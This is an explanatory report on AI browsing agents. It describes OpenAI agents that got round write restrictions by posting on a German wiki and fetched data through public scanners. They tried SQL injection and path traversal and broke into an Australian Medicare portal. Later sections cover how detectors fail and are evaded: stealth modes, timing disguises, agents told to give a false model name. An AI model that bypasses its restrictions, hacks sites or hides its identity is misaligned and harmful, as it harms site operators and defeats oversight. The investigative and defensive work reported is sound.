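The search began with DSEWiki, a dormant wiki for German-speaking programmers. Willison, a software developer who republished the investigators' data, dates the agents' first batches of links there to 24 May. A moderator removed the links as spam on 2 June. The agents returned on 16 June and made about 13,000 edits over the next week.

The agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up online, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). Their developer had meant them to read the internet but not write to it. They found they could post on a German wiki and used it as a message board. The wiki's moderator noticed them within nine days, but could have deleted their posts as spam without knowing who or what wrote them.

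Reuters reported the story in early September, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Researchers now had a large sample of agent activity from a known source, which is rare outside a laboratory, and they could compare other traces with it. Axios reports that volunteers began finding new sites within hours. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) counts six independent investigations, which together found more than ten further sites.

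Some of the evidence came from Vanderbilt University, which publishes statistics about visits to its website. Fortune (2026) reports that agents had requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times. Their requests wrote queries about FBI crime data, and one person's access key, into a log that anyone could read. The university might have taken this for a strange surge of interest in one news item, but someone who already knew what the agents were researching could recognise the task.

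### Thirty thousand scans

The security service urlquery.net lets people check a suspicious link without opening it themselves. It opens the link in its own browser and publishes a report with the page's title, a screenshot and the addresses the browser contacted. An agent with restricted internet access can use it to fetch a page and read the result in the report.

Most of the methods a website could use to detect an agent fail when the agent visits through urlquery. The site's server receives the visit from urlquery's network and browser, so the connection and browser fingerprint reveal nothing about who asked for the page. But urlquery's public report records what the visitor requested and when.

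Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) collected about 30,000 scans that agents may have requested between November 2025 and September 2026. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, published their study, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, on 23 September with partners from MIT and elsewhere.

People normally submit links they distrust, but these scans were used to request narrow facts from public data providers. The visitors also tried more inventive methods when a request failed. On 6 March, one tried to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics directly, then through a service that converts web pages into text, and finally by putting a small program in a web address.

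A programmer writing a scraper might take the same three steps, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Later activity makes the evidence much stronger. From mid-April, the same unusual technique appeared in thousands of scans, aimed at many of the data sources the wiki agents had sought. This scanning then collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki, which would be unlikely if two unrelated groups were responsible.

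The agents also repeated themselves often. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, reports that the scans happened within three months. The high volume made the activity easy to spot, but it is weak evidence of an AI agent because a fixed script can produce it more easily.

Cable and colleagues sorted their evidence into higher and moderate confidence. They are less sure about the bursts of attempts in November 2025 to retrieve historical theme-park statistics and Thai government data. Those attempts were simpler, and their main link to the later ones is that they targeted the same sources.

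The grades are judgements, so they don't measure error rates. In a laboratory study, researchers know which sessions came from agents and can count their mistakes. Here, only the developer's logs could show how many of the 30,000 scans came from people or ordinary scripts.

### Three attempted hacks

In three cases, the agents failed to get data by normal means and then tried to break into the site that held it.

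| Dates in 2026 | Target | Linked to the wiki agents |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico's digital library | No |
| 28 May | Data USA, a public statistics site | Yes |
| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) | Yes |

The agents tried SQL injection (writing a query so that the database treats part of it as a command) against the university's library. They also tried path traversal (requesting a file outside the folders that a site shares). Cable and colleagues found only a few such probes at each site and no evidence that any succeeded. None of the agents' tasks seems to have been related to computer security.

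Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the AIHW to the wiki agents by their shared targets, tactics and timing. OpenAI's confirmation then linked the wiki agents to the company. Without that confirmation, researchers might have concluded that the same group of agents was behind the wiki and the hacking attempts, but they could not have been sure whose agents they were.

The evidence for the AIHW attempt is particularly good because a related message survives from the wiki. On 21 June, during the attempts on the institute's site, an agent asked on the wiki for exact AIHW prescription figures for districts in Victoria, and for the technical names needed to download them from Tableau, the software that displays the institute's data. The attempts recorded on urlquery.net targeted the institute's Tableau pages.

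Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned these habits over one or more rounds of training, progressing from simple lookups in November to workarounds in March and hacking attempts in May. They say the evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The evidence would also fit a change of model, or different operators in November and March.

Similar scans continued until at least 16 September, after the wiki story became public. Agents may also have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange that month, according to Nolan (2026), *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*.

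### A question from a benchmark

A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), which added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Anyone can ask the archive to save a page immediately. Like urlquery.net, it fetches the page itself and keeps a public copy.

On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests through the archive to a US Department of Education site with data on civil rights in schools. That is an average of more than two a second for the whole day. Each request used number codes for the year, the measure and the state, and some of the codes were revealing:

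| Code in the requests | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Year 9 | The 2017–2018 school year |
| Measure 130 | Students reported as victims of race-based bullying |
| States 11, 28, 41 and 46 | The four states named in a benchmark question |

The question is number 250 in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well AI systems find information online. It asks which of North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of racial harassment or bullying in 2017–2018. There are 230,300 ways to choose four states out of 50, so a visitor that concentrated on these four, in the right year and for the right measure, was probably working on this question. But the agents also tried codes to find out what they meant, so some of their requests would have matched the question anyway.

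More than 10,000 of the requests carried an extra tag beginning with "oai". In an example Cable and colleagues published, the digits after "oai" are a computer timestamp for 17 seconds before the archive saved the page. The tag may have been there to make each address unique, so that the archive would fetch a fresh copy.

The letters suggest OpenAI, but anyone can put any letters in a web address, just as anyone can fake a user-agent string. They are more persuasive because they appeared alongside the same tactics that agents OpenAI had confirmed as its own used that month. Cable and colleagues add that 99.6% of the tagged requests used a combination of the three kinds of code. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the codes in their own example are for a different year, measure and state from those in the question.

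The hacking attempt was a small part of this traffic. Within about 40 seconds, the agents tried state codes such as 0, −1 and 999, left the code blank and asked for two states at once. They then added a condition that is always true, which can make a badly protected database return everything. The attempt seems to have failed, and the department told reporters that it had seen no impact on its services.

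The archive also held 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, made on 28 May and 9 June. The visitor was looking for records of divorces between 1905 and 1911, and 13 of the requests contained hacking attempts. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI, although the visitor used the same archive, wanted similarly obscure information and probed for weaknesses in a similar way.

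Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists cases that volunteers found in October. In one, models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families tried to get around bot checks and register with the US Environmental Protection Agency while working on public benchmarks. The model and operator remain unknown in two other cases. One involved searches of historical newspapers through urlquery.net. In the other, the code for answering one benchmark question was split across 42 web addresses.

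Using urlquery.net therefore doesn't identify an agent as OpenAI's. Neither does working on a well-known benchmark, because many developers test their models on the same public questions. A match can show that a visitor was probably an AI agent and what it was trying to do, but it is much weaker evidence of who was running it.

### Forty-eight hours at Asymmetric Security

Asymmetric Security, a company that investigates computer intrusions, spent a weekend studying the same activity. Like Transluce, it used only public data. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Rogue Agents Investigation*. Smalley (2026) reports that the company counted 55 sites targeted between March and 20 September, including the FBI's crime data explorer and the Mayo Clinic's site, in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*.

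Majid and colleagues concluded that the agents had started with research tasks, possibly as part of an evaluation, and looked for ways around their restrictions when they got stuck. The researchers also found attempts to open exposed configuration files and to create accounts with disposable email addresses.

Their main addition concerns staging environments, which are copies of a website that its developers use to test changes before release and that are not meant for visitors. The agents reached the AIHW's copy, and similar activity targeted those of Data USA and the UN's trade and development body. Some requests returned data, but as far as the investigators know, all of it was publicly available elsewhere. This is consistent with Transluce's finding that the hacking attempts in its records had apparently failed.

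Majid and colleagues could not rule out that agents had accessed sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods left records that the investigators could not read or that no longer existed. Cable and colleagues add a similar caveat because urlquery.net also allows private scans, which outsiders can't see.

Both investigations relied on urlquery.net, Arquivo.pt and the messages from the wiki, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they had used separate evidence. Asymmetric also re-examined an attempted hack that Transluce had already reported. Asymmetric's work makes it more likely that Transluce read the records correctly, but it can't show whether those records are complete or independently confirm that OpenAI's agents made all the requests.

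### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme. This was the best-known break-in of the period, but it was not among the three that Cable and colleagues found. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from papers tabled in the Australian parliament, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the date the agency contacted OpenAI. The dates below are in Australian time.

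| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am (18 June in the US) | The agent fails to get non-public data from the AIHW, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's security team finds the email in a daily check |
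| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists |
| 22 September | The agency contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

The portal's operators do not appear to have noticed the agent. The published timeline lists no alert or investigation at Services Australia in the 83 days between the break-in and OpenAI's email. After reading the email, staff first had to check whether the vulnerability was real, which they would hardly have needed to do if they had already been investigating an intrusion. However, the tabled papers mostly concern the government's response to the email, so they might not mention a minor alert in June that nobody followed up.

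Some automated defences probably reacted, because an entry in the AI Incident Database describes the agent as bypassing repeated access blocks. But a server can refuse a request without anyone learning that an AI agent sent it, and the operators may have had little reason to examine a few odd requests to a site that anyone could use anonymously. A honeypot among the portal's internal files might have given them a clearer warning.

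A developer's logs are much better evidence than an outsider's web archive, but someone still has to search them. OpenAI had the agent's logs and took nearly two months to find the breach. It found the breach during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which, according to Bot Mutiny, followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

The dates also show that the public records were incomplete. OpenAI's agent had already failed to get data from the AIHW before it turned to Medicare. Cable and colleagues found attempts on the AIHW from about two days later, so those must have been different attempts.

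### Was it a hack?

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that the agent had accessed public and non-public files and written files to an internal server. Albanese called the incident a hack.

Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) argues that this language claimed more than the evidence supported. The portal exists to give anyone aggregate health statistics without a login, and OpenAI's public account mentioned only these statistics and the names of internal files. Neither side had evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. When Novaknown published the article on 24 September, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that the agent had written files.

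OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which came out later, removes most of this doubt. In it, the company said its model had found a way to run instructions on the server by sending them through the public interface. The model used this to look at some of the portal's internal code and configuration and to list its files. It also wrote a small test file to the server and opened it. OpenAI also accepts in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government sites "in ways they were not authorised to".

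In the ordinary technical sense, this was a hack. The portal was open to the public, but its operators had not invited visitors to run instructions on the server. Novaknown's objection is still relevant to how serious the breach was, because the agent's test file was small and the company found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or kept its access. The objection is also relevant to intent, because the agent's research task gives no reason to assume that anyone meant to break in.

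### Public logs and private knowledge

The outside investigations succeeded largely because so many agents used the same few public services. A site owner could have examined only the requests to their own site, and would have traced them to urlquery.net or Arquivo.pt. Researchers could use the services' own records to follow one task across several sites and notice when the same methods appeared elsewhere. This partly solves the problem, described by Chocron and colleagues, that no single party has all the evidence.

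Searching public records works only as long as services publish what their visitors do. If urlquery.net had kept its scans private by default, the requests would still have reached their targets, but outsiders would have had almost nothing to search. Public records also contain a lot that users may not have meant to reveal, like the access key in Vanderbilt's log.

Recognising an agent's task also takes some luck. Researchers could match the Education Department requests to a benchmark question because Google had published the benchmark. An agent working on a company's private evaluation, or for an ordinary user, might have sent equally strange requests that nobody could have traced to a known task.

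To attribute activity, outsiders depended heavily on what OpenAI chose to confirm. Satter and Seetharaman report that in early September the company said it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". Its security team had already documented the Medicare breach by then. The statement may have been accurate, since the Hugging Face attack was more serious, but researchers could not tell from it that an Australian government server was worth investigating.

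PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that Australia consider mandatory reporting. It also found that the government's incident procedures were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Services Australia had the compromised server, but for almost a month after OpenAI documented the breach, only OpenAI knew that the agent logs it held were connected to that server.

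## How many false alarms would these detectors raise in real traffic?

Investigators could take days to decide whether a batch of old scans came from AI agents, but a website that runs a detector has to judge every visitor automatically. How often the website will be wrong depends on both the detector and how many of its visitors are agents.

### How common are agents?

*Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) covers 9.8 million visitors recorded over 30 days by Telltale Bot, a detection service sold by Packer's company, Quantable. The service classed 0.2% of them as AI agents browsing for a person and 44% as bots. Excluding bots, about one visitor in 300 was an agent.

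DataDome, which also sells bot detection, reported a figure that sounds very different. It recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents between July and September 2026, according to *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Packer counts only visitors whose browsers run the page's scripts, while DataDome counts requests, and a single visitor can send many of them. DataDome's total also includes crawlers, which may fetch millions of pages without running a script. Two of Meta's crawlers sent 12.4 billion requests, half of the total. Agents operating a browser, the kind Packer counts, sent 58.2 million requests in September, less than 1% of DataDome's monthly average.

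Both companies benefit if agents seem common, so Packer's low figure is a little more believable than a high one would be. But Telltale Bot has only a few dozen customers, and Packer suspects that many signed up because they already had trouble with bots. Packer checked the figure against a study by Microsoft's analytics service Clarity, which found 5.2 million agent sessions on 230,511 sites, or about 23 per site. Agents would make up roughly 0.2% of sessions if those sites averaged 10,000 sessions a month, and about 0.05% if they averaged 50,000.

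Packer's 0.2% is also the share of visitors that a detector, Telltale Bot, flagged as agents, not a count of known agents. Telltale Bot's false-positive rate therefore can't be much above 0.2%, but some of the visitors it flagged may have been people, and it will have missed any agents it can't recognise.

Agents' share of traffic also varies between sites. DataDome reports that agents, broadly defined, accounted for 9.75% of one customer's traffic over 30 days. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* cites a report by the security firm HUMAN, which found that more than 95% of AI-driven traffic was in retail, media and travel. An airline should therefore expect more agents than most sites. The number of agents is also growing. DataDome's count of requests from agents operating a browser more than quadrupled between August and September, partly because Meta launched Muse.

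### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the airline has 1,000,000 visitors, of whom 0.2%, or 2,000, are agents. Its detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 1,900 agents and wrongly flags 9,980 of the other 998,000 visitors. Only 1,900 of its 11,880 alarms are correct, a precision of 16%.

In general, if s is the share of agents, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate,

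precision = rs / (rs + f(1 − s))

The table gives the precision for a recall of 95%.

| False-positive rate | Agents are 0.2% of visitors | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 24% | 78% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 66% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

Even if the detector caught every agent, precision in the example would rise only from 16% to 17%. The airline needs a lower false-positive rate. When agents make up 0.2% of traffic, that rate has to fall below about 0.19% for most alarms to be correct.

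Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the argument to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting intruders. It finds that most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected. They later realised this was because malicious commands were so rare.

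The airline could improve its precision by running the detector only on pages where agents make up a larger share of visitors, such as the payment page. In the Clarity study, 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout. Suppose 3% of the airline's other visitors do. Then 500 agents and 29,940 others reach the payment page. The detector correctly flags 475 agents and wrongly flags 299 other visitors, so its precision rises to 61%. This assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 1%, but it may be higher on this page because people often let their browser fill in payment forms.

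The airline could also use an imprecise detector to count agents, as long as it knows the error rates. If the detector flags a share q of all visitors, the estimated share of agents is

s = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, q is 1.188%, which gives the correct answer of 0.2%. But a small error in the false-positive rate, f, makes a large difference to the estimate. If the airline believed f was 1.1% when it was really 1%, the estimate would fall to 0.09%.

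Many of the false alarms could be ordinary bots. If 44% of the million visitors are bots, and the detector flags 5% of the bots but only 0.1% of people, it wrongly flags 22,000 bots and 558 people. The flagged bots would matter little to an airline that blocks all automation, but the detector's precision would be only 8% for an airline that wants to admit agents and refuse scrapers, or to bill agents' operators.

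### What laboratory scores leave open

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agents produced 7,000 of the 7,546 sessions, or 93%. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 99.9% on that mixture, compared with 16% at the airline. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for detecting rare events, but warns that both can mislead when a test contains too many of those events.

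Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the mixture in this way. The airline could apply laboratory estimates of both to its own share of agents if the studies included enough people, but they include too few to measure the false-positive rate precisely. Even if a detector makes no mistakes on n independent human sessions, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The table applies a slightly more exact version of this rule to three studies.

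| Study | Source of the human sessions | Human sessions tested | Highest plausible false-positive rate after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 56 students | About 109 | 2.7% |
| *Whose Agent Are You?* | 30 people on one laptop | 30 | 9.5% |
| Fayolle and colleagues | The researchers, on two laptops | About 8 per test | 31% |

At a false-positive rate of 2.7%, only about 7% of the airline's alarms would be correct. The real false-positive rate may well be far lower, since the agents behaved so differently from the students, but that can't be established from these experiments.

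Even these limits are too generous, because the sessions were not independent. Each student in the study by Wang and colleagues supplied nine or ten sessions, so if the researchers split the data by session, the classifier had trained on most of the students it was tested on. Scores dropped on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that detectors could also perform worse on unfamiliar people, such as those who use computers differently from students.

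### People who look like agents

False alarms are best documented for people who use privacy tools. Venugopalan and colleagues tested their rules for contradictory fingerprints on several browsers and extensions. The rules flagged every request from Tor, a browser that hides its user's location by relaying traffic through other computers, because the browser's time zone didn't match the location suggested by the relay's address. DataDome's detector also flagged every Tor request, along with 41% of the test requests from Brave, a browser that disguises some details of its user's machine. BotD flagged no requests from either browser.

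Few people use either browser, but agents are rare too. If 1% of the airline's million visitors used Brave and the detector flagged a tenth of them, it would wrongly flag 1,000 people, compared with 2,000 agents in total. Safari and two popular ad blockers triggered no alarms under the researchers' rules, because they block trackers without altering the fingerprint.

Behavioural detectors could have a more serious problem with assistive technology. Somebody who navigates by keyboard may leave no pointer path, and somebody who dictates can enter a paragraph without pressing a key. A screen reader, which reads a page aloud to a blind user, can move directly to a button further down. Password managers and autofill enter a whole name or address at once. All of these behaviours resemble the traces that revealed agents in the laboratory.

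There appear to be no published rates for how often agent detectors mistakenly flag users of assistive technology, and the main experiments on browsing agents don't report any for users of password managers or autofill. A site owner would struggle to measure the rate for screen-reader users from ordinary logs. BOIA's *Can You Detect Screen Reader Users?* (2023) explains that screen readers work on top of an ordinary browser and don't identify themselves to the site. Asking visitors to declare a screen reader would let the site count them, but they would have to disclose a disability for ordinary tasks such as booking a flight.

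People with no special software can also look like agents. Akamai, another company that sells bot detection, found that the people its model mistook for agents tended to open a page, click one link and leave. Akamai expects better training data to reduce these errors, though such a short visit leaves little evidence for telling a person from an agent.

A site owner can also harm people by adding a crude rule to a good detector. Internet providers that are short of IP addresses often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's bot detection labelled a median of 4.8% of requests from shared addresses as bots, and 4.7% from other addresses. But site owners using Cloudflare limited traffic from shared addresses three times as often, probably because many people using one address look like one very busy visitor.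 Shared addresses are especially common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, so people there are more likely to be slowed down or refused because of what others on the same address did.

Venugopalan and colleagues suggest giving suspected bots a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them. This would make most false alarms much less harmful if people could pass easily. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 managers in an online survey found the value hidden in a visual test, taking 10.7 seconds on average. At that failure rate, about 55 of the airline's 9,980 wrongly flagged visitors would fail. But a blind customer couldn't pass a visual test, and may be among those the detector is most likely to flag. CAPTCHAs also help only if agents fail them, and several agents passed the ones that Fayolle and colleagues tested.

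### Sessions shared by a person and an agent

A traveller might log in to the airline's site, ask Claude for Chrome to fill in the booking, and then take over to check the price and pay. Neither "person" nor "agent" is the right label for the whole visit. The experiments avoided this problem by having either a person or an agent do each task from start to finish.

Such a visit would contain human typing, human pointer movement and several boxes filled without keystrokes. A person using autofill could leave almost the same record. Even if the airline interpreted the record correctly, blocking the visit would also turn away a customer who was ready to pay.

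A detector that labels individual actions would suit this case better than one that labels whole visits. The airline could require a person to confirm the payment, whether a person or an agent had picked the date. But the detector would have less evidence for each decision, and the airline would have to work out where the agent stopped and the person took over.

Cookies can also cause errors when a person and an agent share a browser. Venugopalan and colleagues propose storing a successful CAPTCHA result in a cookie so that people don't have to repeat the test, but an agent in the same browser can use that cookie. If the airline instead remembers the browser as an agent's, it may turn the traveller away the next day. Shared visits also make Packer's count ambiguous, because each could reasonably count as an agent, a person or both.

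### Bots that pose as well-known agents

Some false alarms come from bots that pretend to be AI agents. In data from January and February 2026, DataDome found 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User. A scraper may do this because some sites allow bots with these names and block unknown ones.

The false requests under those two names equal about 0.3% of the 7.9 billion AI-agent requests DataDome recorded in those months. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4%, so even under that name about 98% of requests passed DataDome's checks. Names are therefore fairly reliable for a rough count of AI crawlers.

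Names are much less reliable when a site owner wants to know who caused a problem. An aggressive scraper has more reason to borrow a name than a well-behaved one, so impostors could make up far more than 2.4% of the requests that prompt a complaint. An airline that trusted the name might accuse OpenAI of something a stranger did. It could avoid this by checking the operator's published addresses or a signature, but DataDome reports that 80% of sites don't verify the identity of agents. Researchers borrow names too. Chen and colleagues requested pages from thousands of sites as ChatGPT-User, and any log that relied on names would have recorded those requests as visits from OpenAI.

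### A convincing field test

Venugopalan and colleagues did not test their rules on a large sample of real users because it would have been hard to establish which ones were bots. An airline could solve part of this problem by combining several sources of evidence.

It would have to fix the detector and its threshold in advance, then run it silently on all visitors for several weeks, without blocking anyone. It could then ask random samples of flagged and unflagged customers whether they had used an agent. Some would answer wrongly or not at all, but the answers would give a rough estimate of precision among customers. Visitors who never booked would be harder to reach.

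The same survey would reveal little about recall. In the earlier example, the detector misses 100 agents among 988,120 unflagged visitors, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain a missed agent only about a tenth of the time. To measure recall, the airline would need to send in its own agents, running on many different computers and doing ordinary customers' tasks. These agents should include products and versions released after the detector was trained. Agents that sign their requests could provide more examples if the airline hid the signatures from the detector, but those agents come from operators willing to identify themselves.

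To measure false alarms, the airline would need thousands of people using their own devices. If a detector flagged none of about 3,000 people, its false-positive rate would probably be below 0.1%. Showing that the rate was probably below 0.01% would take about 30,000. The average could be low even if the rate in a small group were high, so the airline would have to recruit enough people who use screen readers, dictation, password managers, privacy browsers and shared addresses to report a separate rate for each. It would also need visits by scripted browsers, and visits in which a person and an agent take turns, with the time of each handover recorded.

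## Does detection still work when agents are built to avoid it?

A field test like this would show how well a detector works on the agents that visit a site today. The result might not hold for long, because agents change and some operators have a reason to hide them. Most published tests used agents that made no effort to hide. There is some evidence about agents that changed in ordinary updates, and rather less about agents built or told to hide.

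### Agents that make no effort to hide

Wang and colleagues conclude that existing browsing agents "do not actively evade detection out of the box". Most of the agents they ran on their own computers reported those computers' real screen size and processor. The near-perfect detection scores in their study therefore came from agents that were not trying to pass as people. *Whose Agent Are You?* assumes an agent that might give a false name but has no information about the features the detector uses.

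These results are still useful. Most of the commercial products tested don't declare themselves as agents, but they aren't disguised either. An airline that wants to count ordinary assistants, or bill the companies behind them, may rarely need to detect agents that are harder to catch. But the scores are little help in predicting whether the airline's detector would catch a fraudster who had tested an agent against it beforehand.

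### Agents that change in ordinary updates

An update can change a fingerprint even if the developer isn't trying to avoid detection. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools during their four-month study, and their visits in January and February 2026 involved three versions of Browser Use. Wang and colleagues kept their two open-source agents on fixed versions to avoid this problem, but couldn't do the same with commercial products.

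Most of the commercial agents had fairly stable browser fingerprints. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, which produced seven, the most common of them in 64% of its sessions. It reported a Linux system in some sessions and a Mac in others, but its screen size, its 13 processor cores and the single font it listed never changed. A detector that looked only for the most common fingerprint would have missed about a third of the sessions, while one that weighed each feature separately could still have recognised the agent.

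People's browsers change too. Fayolle and colleagues found that Firefox 136 and Firefox 147 open an encrypted connection slightly differently, so their JA4 values differ. If a detector isn't updated, it may start to flag people as well as miss agents.

Detectors that rely on a catalogue have a similar problem. An early version of Agent Detector, a Windows program, lacked one of the two address ranges that Anthropic documents for its models. Canale and Soulis, who built the program, call this kind of gap the main maintenance risk for such a tool.

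It is hard to say how quickly a detector goes out of date, because neither Wang and colleagues nor Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier on one version of an agent and tested it on a later one.

### Stealth modes that backfired

Some tools have a stealth mode meant to get past bot detection. Fayolle and colleagues tested three such modes, from two AI tools, against the seven individual defences on their decoy sites. None got past more of these defences than the ordinary version of the same tool. The first got past four, compared with six without stealth, and the second got past four, compared with five. The third got past five, the same as without stealth, but it also got past a combination of defences that had stopped the ordinary version.

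The modes often failed because they changed some details of the browser but not others, which produced combinations that real browsers rarely show. One reported a permission setting that doesn't exist. Another sent its visits from addresses that reputation services had already flagged. None of the modes changed the fingerprint of the encrypted connection much.

The researchers' own classifier, which scored 0.993 when it used all its evidence, also recognised visits in stealth mode. But its training data included visits in the same modes, so the score doesn't show how it would handle a disguise it had never seen. The stealth modes were also features of public products, and nobody adjusted them after seeing which defences caught them. A developer who read the paper could correct some of their mistakes.

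Contradictions make hiding harder, but many bots have still evaded detection. Venugopalan and colleagues bought commercial bot traffic in 2023, and roughly half of it got past each of two detectors despite containing many implausible details.

### Changing an agent's rhythm and routine

Lugoloobi and colleagues treat the website as a possible attacker trying to identify the model behind a visiting agent, and disguise as a way for users to protect themselves. They tested two disguises against their classifier, which identifies the model from the agent's clicks and timing.

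One disguise added random delays between the agent's actions. The classifier's score dropped sharply, and longer delays lowered it further. Retraining the classifier on delayed visits restored most of its accuracy on all four sets of tasks. The retrained classifier relied less on when the agent acted and more on what it did, such as where it clicked and how often it followed links.

The other disguise was the fixed shopping procedure described earlier, which cut the score from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining the classifier only on visits that followed the procedure raised the score to 0.955, slightly higher than without a disguise. The original classifier had failed because the procedure changed the four models' behavior in ways it hadn't seen, but the models still behaved differently enough from each other for the retrained classifier to tell them apart.

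Retraining was easy here because the researchers had created the disguises and knew which visits used them. A site owner could do much the same with a public product by running it on the site and recording the visits. This might not take many visits, since the classifier came close to its best performance with less than a third of the training data, or about 50 visits per model for three of the four task sets.

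If an operator has modified an agent privately, the site owner has no labelled examples to train on. The owner may not realise that the classifier needs retraining, because it was poor at flagging models it had not been trained on. Lugoloobi and colleagues accept that a private or frequently changed procedure could increase the data needed.

These experiments tested only whether a disguise could hide which model an agent was using. An agent whose model the classifier misidentified might still have been easy to distinguish from a person.

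### Agents told to give a false name

Shibboleth, the system of decoys built by Pasquini and colleagues, gets most of its accuracy from agents that state which model they run on, but an attacker can tell an agent to lie. The researchers tested this with six models on the decoy that poses as an office approving changes. They told each agent never to reveal its model and to name a specific other model when asked. The agents named the false model in 92% of runs and their real one in the other 8%.

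| How the system identified the model | No instruction to lie | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name only | 95% | 8% |
| Writing only | 81% | 77% |
| Declared name first, then writing | 100% | 8% |
| The same, but accepting only names of models with stored writing samples | 100% | 79% |

The agents' writing was almost as recognisable when they lied about their names. The rule in the last row therefore ignores a declared name unless the defender has samples of that model's writing for comparison.

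The test was fairly favourable to the defender. The system already had samples from each model in the same harness and on the same kind of task. In the main experiment, where the harness was unfamiliar, writing alone identified the right model only 51% of the time on this decoy. Agents were also told to hide their names but weren't asked to change how they wrote. The rule could reject the three false names because the researchers had no samples from the models those names belonged to.

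The rule would also discard an agent's truthful answer if it named a model the defender had never tested, and the system would then pick the known model with the most similar style. It would have discarded the report of DeepSeek-V4.1 from the open internet, one of the more interesting results of the small trial.

An attacker can also avoid the decoy. Pasquini and colleagues cite work in which attack agents skip any machine they suspect of being a honeypot. Pasquini's team calls deception a "depreciating asset" because each trick becomes less useful as it becomes known. This is partly why they automated the design of new traps. Automation lets defenders replace a trap quickly, but they still have to notice that the old one has stopped working.

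### Agents with nothing false to expose

Checks for contradictions find little in an agent that runs in its user's own browser, because the details it reports are true. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome passed every defence in the tests by Fayolle and colleagues without needing a stealth mode.

This weakens an argument in *Whose Agent Are You?* about the difficulty of evasion. The paper estimates that faking the encrypted connection would take the most effort, imitating human behaviour would also take a fair amount, and altering request timing and headers would take less. It adds that an agent that faked only some of these would probably still give itself away, but leaves testing to future work. The reasoning is plausible for a program that pretends to be Chrome, but an agent that uses the real Chrome doesn't have to fake the connection or the headers. A site would have to rely mainly on the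 agent's behaviour.

Hardware checks might not help much either. Fayolle and colleagues expect future defences to rely more on signals backed by a device's hardware. Such a signal can show that the visitor's laptop is genuine, but not whether its owner or an agent is using the browser.

An employer who controls the laptop has more evidence, but would still miss some agents that use relays or run only briefly. Canale and Soulis's study excludes deliberate evasion by someone with administrator rights, so it doesn't show how well Agent Detector would work against a technically skilled employee trying to hide an agent.

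### Must imitation win in the end?

One argument that detection will eventually fail is that a detector can use only what it observes, so it can't distinguish agents from people if both produce the same observations. Developers can keep improving their agents, but website operators can't expect customers to change how they type to make detection easier.

The argument can be made precise with the total variation distance, TV, used earlier to compare two agents' answers at a decoy. Let A be the distribution of everything the site observes during agents' visits, and H the same for people's visits. For any detector with recall r and false-positive rate f,

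r − f ≤ TV(A, H)

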